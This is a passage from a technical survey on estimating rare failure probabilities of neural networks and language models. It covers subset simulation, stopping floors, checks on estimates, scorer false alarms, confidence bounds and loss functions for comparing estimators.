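In the same comparison, Angell and colleagues' method had a standard deviation of $3.72\times10^{-5}$. By the same calculation, its gain is 0.62, far below the tenfold saving in its own tests. This does not refute the earlier result, because a rival group ran the comparison on a different model and event, but it suggests that the saving depends heavily on how well steering suits the failure.

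Another advantage of weighted ensemble is that its responses can be reused if the definition of failure changes later. In a test on a different story, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true probability of failure from $4.4\times10^{-5}$ to $2.9\times10^{-4}$. They then estimated the new probability from the old responses. Estimates from the versions of weighted ensemble guided by hidden states were within about 2% of the true value on average. Estimates from the two importance-sampling methods were about 60% too low because those methods had concentrated their sampling on the original, narrower failure event.

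The tests on harmful responses involve much more common failures. In the three categories reported for Llama-3.1-8B, the failure probabilities range from 0.25% to 3.8%. Each method had five runs of 1,024 responses. The random-sampling column is calculated from the reference probability.

| Failure probability | Standard deviation, random sampling | Score only | Hidden states, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
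| 3.79% | 0.60% | 1.18% | 0.76% |
| 2.59% | 0.50% | 0.41% | 0.52% |
| 0.25% | 0.16% | 0.15% | 0.07% |

For the two more common failures, random sampling would have been about as precise as the white-box version. The white-box version had a clear advantage only at 0.25%, and five runs are too few to measure that advantage well.

A black-box tester can use only the version guided by the score alone, which was worse than random sampling on the toxic story and showed no consistent advantage here. Liu and colleagues suggest that a separate text-embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, could group partial responses without access to the tested model's hidden states, but they have not yet tried this.

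## When can an empty search or a tiny estimate be believed?

When Webb and colleagues used splitting on a small collision network, formal verification confirmed every estimate of zero. Testers of larger networks rarely have such a proof. They know only that the search found nothing, or that it returned an estimate such as $10^{-40}$, which is too small to check by random sampling.

### Four explanations for an empty search

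A guided search may find no failures because none exist. But it may also have stopped before reaching very rare failures, its signal may have led it away from them, or its sampler may have got stuck, with copies that hardly move. The search can return the same result in all four cases, so the tester needs other evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| No failure exists | A formal proof that covers the whole neighbourhood |
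| Failures are rarer than the stopping floor | A run with a lower floor finds some |
| The signal led elsewhere | A different signal finds some with the same floor |
| The sampler got stuck | More moves per level change the result |

If the threshold on $J$ was still rising steadily when the search stopped, a slightly longer search might have found failures. If it levelled off at −0.05, either no neighbour scores higher or the population may be stuck on a local peak. If new runs level off at different values, at least some of them stopped short of the maximum.

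Part of a test can sometimes be settled by proof. Webb and colleagues compared their estimates for 50 MNIST digits with certificates from a method that computes a region containing every output the network can produce in a neighbourhood of the image. If every output in that region gives the right class, the neighbourhood contains no failures. A certificate therefore proves that an image is robust, a counterexample proves that it isn't, and images with neither remain undecided. At a radius of 0.1, the certificates took too much memory to compute until the network had been through 32 rounds of robustness training, and at 0.2 and 0.3 they took too much throughout training.

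### What a stopping floor hides

Subset simulation stops once its estimate falls below a set probability, called the stopping floor. Webb and colleagues set this floor at $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$, in their experiment on robustness training, and their program returns zero for a run that reaches it. Huang and colleagues set theirs at $e^{-100}$, or about $4\times10^{-44}$, in SAFARI, and their tables show such a run as −100, the natural log of the floor. The zero and the −100 mean only that the estimate fell below the floor.

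An average log probability can combine measured values with values that are only upper limits because the estimate stopped at a floor. For GradCAM on 20 ImageNet photographs, SAFARI reports an average log probability of −98.725 for a changed explanation. The average would be the same if 19 photographs had reached a floor of −100 and one had a log probability of −74.5. In that case, the true average could be far lower.

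For random noise, either floor is low enough. Someone who drew a billion random neighbours every second for the age of the universe would draw about $4\times10^{26}$, and would almost certainly never find a failure with a probability of $10^{-44}$. A higher floor would often be enough, and it takes fewer queries. With populations of 2,500 and 250 moves per copy, a run that stops at $10^{-12}$ takes about 7.5 million queries, compared with about 27 million for a run that continues to SAFARI's floor.

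Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss counterexamples whose total probability is below the floor, or even zero, and that an effective adversary could still use them. They write that against such an adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

SAFARI's results show that this can happen. Besides the CelebA network trained with a Hessian penalty, subset simulation reached the floor in the cases below, even though the genetic search found changed explanations. FullGrad is an explanation tool that combines gradient maps from several layers.

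| Case | Lowest correlation, genetic search | Log probability, subset simulation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LIME with fixed patches | 0.0004 | −100 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.25 | −100 |
| ImageNet, FullGrad | 0.32 | −100 |
| CelebA, LIME with fixed patches | 0.35 | −100 |

These figures are averages over several images. An average correlation below 0.4 still means that at least some images had a failure, and an average of −100 means that practically every image reached the floor.

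These failures may really be that rare, because a failure region can be wide and still have almost no volume in high dimensions. A cube of failures nine tenths as wide as a CIFAR-10 neighbourhood would fill only $0.9^{3072}$ of it, or about $10^{-141}$, which is below both floors. But the published averages cannot rule out that subset simulation missed the failures.

### Checking the estimate

The most direct check is to make the failure easier to reach until random sampling can measure it too. To do this, Webb and colleagues enlarged the radius, and Huang and colleagues changed the correlation cut-off. Huang and colleagues' random sampling took 22 minutes per estimate for MNIST and 154 minutes for CIFAR-10.

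The intermediate thresholds in subset simulation are easier events that can also be checked by random sampling. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the fourth threshold was $J=-0.05$, with an estimated probability of $10^{-4}$. A million random samples would put about 100 neighbours above that threshold, enough to check the estimate to within about 10%. Agreement there doesn't guarantee that the later levels are right, since rarer events need more moves. If the two methods agree at $10^{-2}$ but differ by 20% at $10^{-3}$ and by half at $10^{-4}$, the tester has good reason to distrust an estimate of $10^{-12}$.

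The next check is to repeat the run with new random seeds. This reveals scatter, but not an error that every run shares. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated its activation-splitting method five times on each of 264 targets. For a typical target, the standard deviation between runs was at most a factor of 1.26. But the error varied from one target to another by a factor of between 5 and more than 1,000, so some estimates were consistently and badly wrong.

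Rerunning the search with new seeds can also miss a failure region that earlier runs missed. If each run has a 10% chance of reaching the main region, five runs will all miss it 59% of the time. If one run out of five gives a much higher estimate than the rest, the tester shouldn't discard it as an outlier, because it may be the only run that reached the region.

Increasing the number of moves per level tests whether the sampler is stuck. On CIFAR-10, Webb and colleagues tried between 100 and 2,000 moves, and the estimates settled as the number grew. If the estimates had kept changing, even 2,000 moves would have been too few.

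A sampler can pass this check and still give a wrong answer. In the language-model experiments, the acceptance rate stayed near its target of 57% even in runs whose estimates were far too low. In the runs examined most closely, each level had 900 moves, and a copy's score became nearly independent of its earlier values within a few dozen. The errors more probably came from the distribution the method had fitted to the activations than from too few moves. This measure would also miss a copy that moves freely within one failure region but never crosses to another.

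Repeating the search with a different signal tests whether the first one guided it the wrong way. Wang and colleagues could tell which of SCARCE's signals worked badly on jailbreaks only because they had reference probabilities. When testers don't have these probabilities, Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the signal with the largest one-directional divergence, which is high when most safe cases get scores that failures rarely get.

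Across six types of signal, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.83 with accuracy. This is weak evidence, because a random ordering of six items would do as well about 3% of the time, and Wang and colleagues compared 14 measures. If the measures were independent of each other and had no relation to accuracy, the chance of at least one reaching 0.83 would still be about one in three.

Finally, the tester should count every query. The recount above suggests that SAFARI's efficiency table omits the moves within each level. Wang and colleagues' MNIST counts cover only the final runs and leave out the queries used to screen 13 scores on 50 other images. If a screening run took about as many queries as a final one, the screening took roughly 440 million queries, compared with about 67 million for running one chosen score on the 100 test images. A tester can spread the screening queries over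 many later images, but a comparison with random sampling should include them.

The tester cannot apply the rule of three to a guided search's queries, because the rule requires independent random trials. A million guided queries without a failure therefore do not give an upper limit of $3\times10^{-6}$ on the failure probability.

### Invalid inputs and scorer errors

A search can also report failures that aren't real. For example, a classifier of animal photographs will label a picture of a car as an animal, but that isn't a fault in the classifier. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, count an input as valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the permitted labels. The input doesn't have to look realistic, so a digitally altered dog may look very odd and still be valid if it is recognisable as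 a dog.

They studied five test generators on three classification tasks, with two automated validators and 220 human assessors. Both validators use a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the original training images. If it reconstructs a new image badly, the validator rejects the image as unlike the training data. The cut-off for rejection is again a choice, and one validator lets the tester set the share of ordinary images it will wrongly reject, for example 1%.

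The validators accepted 84% of the generated inputs and agreed with the human assessors 78% of the time. If both figures described the same set of inputs, the assessors would have accepted between 62% and 94%. The validators had difficulty with detailed images, and with simple images that looked unlike the training data but were clear to people.

A valid input can still have the wrong expected label. Generators usually keep the original label after a small change, but Riccio and Tonella found that this label was sometimes wrong. If a search alters a handwritten 4 until people read it as a 9, a classifier that answers "9" is right, but the test records a failure. This is unlikely to happen when a CIFAR-10 photograph is changed by 7 brightness steps, and more likely when a generator redraws the image.

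Scorers cause similar errors when the output is text. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in a million responses, and the model that judges the answers wrongly flags one safe answer in 100,000. The measured failure probability will be about $1.1\times10^{-5}$, eleven times the true value, and about ten out of eleven flagged answers will be harmless. A guided search can make this worse because it looks for whatever raises the score, including the judge's mistakes.

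Testers can correct an estimate for false alarms by reading the flagged failures, if those failures are a representative sample. The last population in subset simulation should be representative, provided the copies have spread out. If 5 of 50 flagged cases turn out to be real, the tester should divide the estimate by about ten. Because so few cases were read, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 40% of its value. The failures from a genetic search are not representative, so their false-alarm rate can't be used to correct an estimate. With importance sampling, the tester should read the cases with the largest weights first, because one of them may account for most of the estimate.

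Reading flagged cases can't reveal failures that the scorer passed as safe. To find those failures, the tester also has to read some unflagged cases, ideally including many that scored just below the cut-off.

### A bound that holds when the run stops early

Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far SCARCE's estimate can exceed the truth. Let $\hat P_l$ be the running estimate after level $l$, and $P_l$ the true probability of the event at that level. The proof assumes that, given everything seen so far, the estimate of each new factor is on average no higher than the true factor. The ratio $\hat P_l/P_l$ then averages at most 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 20 no more than one time in 20. Ville's inequality extends this to the highest value the ratio takes at any point in the run:

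$$P\left(\max_l \frac{\hat P_l}{P_l} \ge \frac{1}{\delta}\right) \le \delta.$$

The tester can check the estimate after every level and stop at any time without weakening the lower confidence limit on the failure probability. If a completed run gives $10^{-6}$, the true probability is at least $5\times10^{-8}$ with 95% confidence.

This is a lower limit on the true probability, but a developer who wants to show that failures are rare needs an upper limit. A program that always returned zero would satisfy the inequality. Wang and colleagues' appendix describes the reported probability as "a statistically valid upper bound", which the inequality does not support. If the run stops before it reaches the failure event, the limit applies only to the easier event at the level where it stopped and gives no lower limit for failures.

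The assumption is also stricter than it looks, because it requires at least a tenth of the whole distribution to lie above each threshold except the last. SCARCE sets each of these thresholds so that exactly a tenth of its samples pass, and records the factor as 0.1. But a threshold taken from random samples is too high about half the time. With 1,000 independent samples, the true share above it is typically between 0.09 and 0.11. Wang and colleagues say the condition held in their experiments, and such small shortfalls matter little beside a twentyfold allowance, but the theorem as stated does not cover them. A stuck sampler could cause much larger errors.

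### Scoring estimators against known probabilities

Researchers can compare estimators on events whose probabilities they already know. Ordinary squared error is a poor measure for this, because the most common events dominate it. Squared error on a logarithmic scale treats a tenfold error alike at $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, but it becomes infinite if any estimate is zero. So does the Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used in the original language-model benchmark:

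$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1,$$

where $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In a real test, nobody would know those.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes the shifted-power loss instead:

$$L = p^{\alpha-2}\int_p^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+s)^\alpha}\,dt.$$

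The small shift $s$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. Without the shift, $\alpha=2$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

Suppose the true probability is $10^{-7}$ and two estimates of it are $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-8}$. With $\alpha=2$ and a negligible shift, the loss is $0.1+2.30-1=1.40$ for the overestimate and $10-2.30-1=6.70$ for the underestimate.

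| $\alpha$ | Tenfold overestimate | Tenfold underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 40.5 |

The paper suggests 1.5 for neutral comparisons between methods and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks.

The choice of $\alpha$ can change which method scores better. Suppose one method always overestimates tenfold, while another is correct three times out of four and otherwise underestimates tenfold. With $\alpha=1.5$, their average losses are 2.96 and 0.74, so the second is better. With $\alpha=2$, their losses are 1.40 and 1.67, so the first is better.

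The same reversal occurred between QLD, which tends to overestimate, and splitting on activations, which sometimes gives estimates that are far too low.

| Layers | QLD, $\alpha=1.5$ | Splitting, $\alpha=1.5$ | QLD, $\alpha=2$ | Splitting, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 17 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

A few severe underestimates can dominate the averages at $\alpha=2$, because the loss grows in proportion to the size of an underestimate but only with the logarithm of an overestimate. An estimate 10,000 times too low has a loss of nearly 10,000, compared with about 8 for one that is 10,000 times too high.

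The true probabilities in the benchmark lie between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. A program that answered "1" for every target would lose between 10.5 and 19.7 points on each at $\alpha=2$, so it would beat splitting on all three networks and QLD on two of them. At $\alpha=1.5$, the same program would lose more than 60,000 points on the rarest targets. A low loss at a high $\alpha$ may therefore show only that a method overestimates, so a tester should also check how far its estimates typically are from the truth in each direction.
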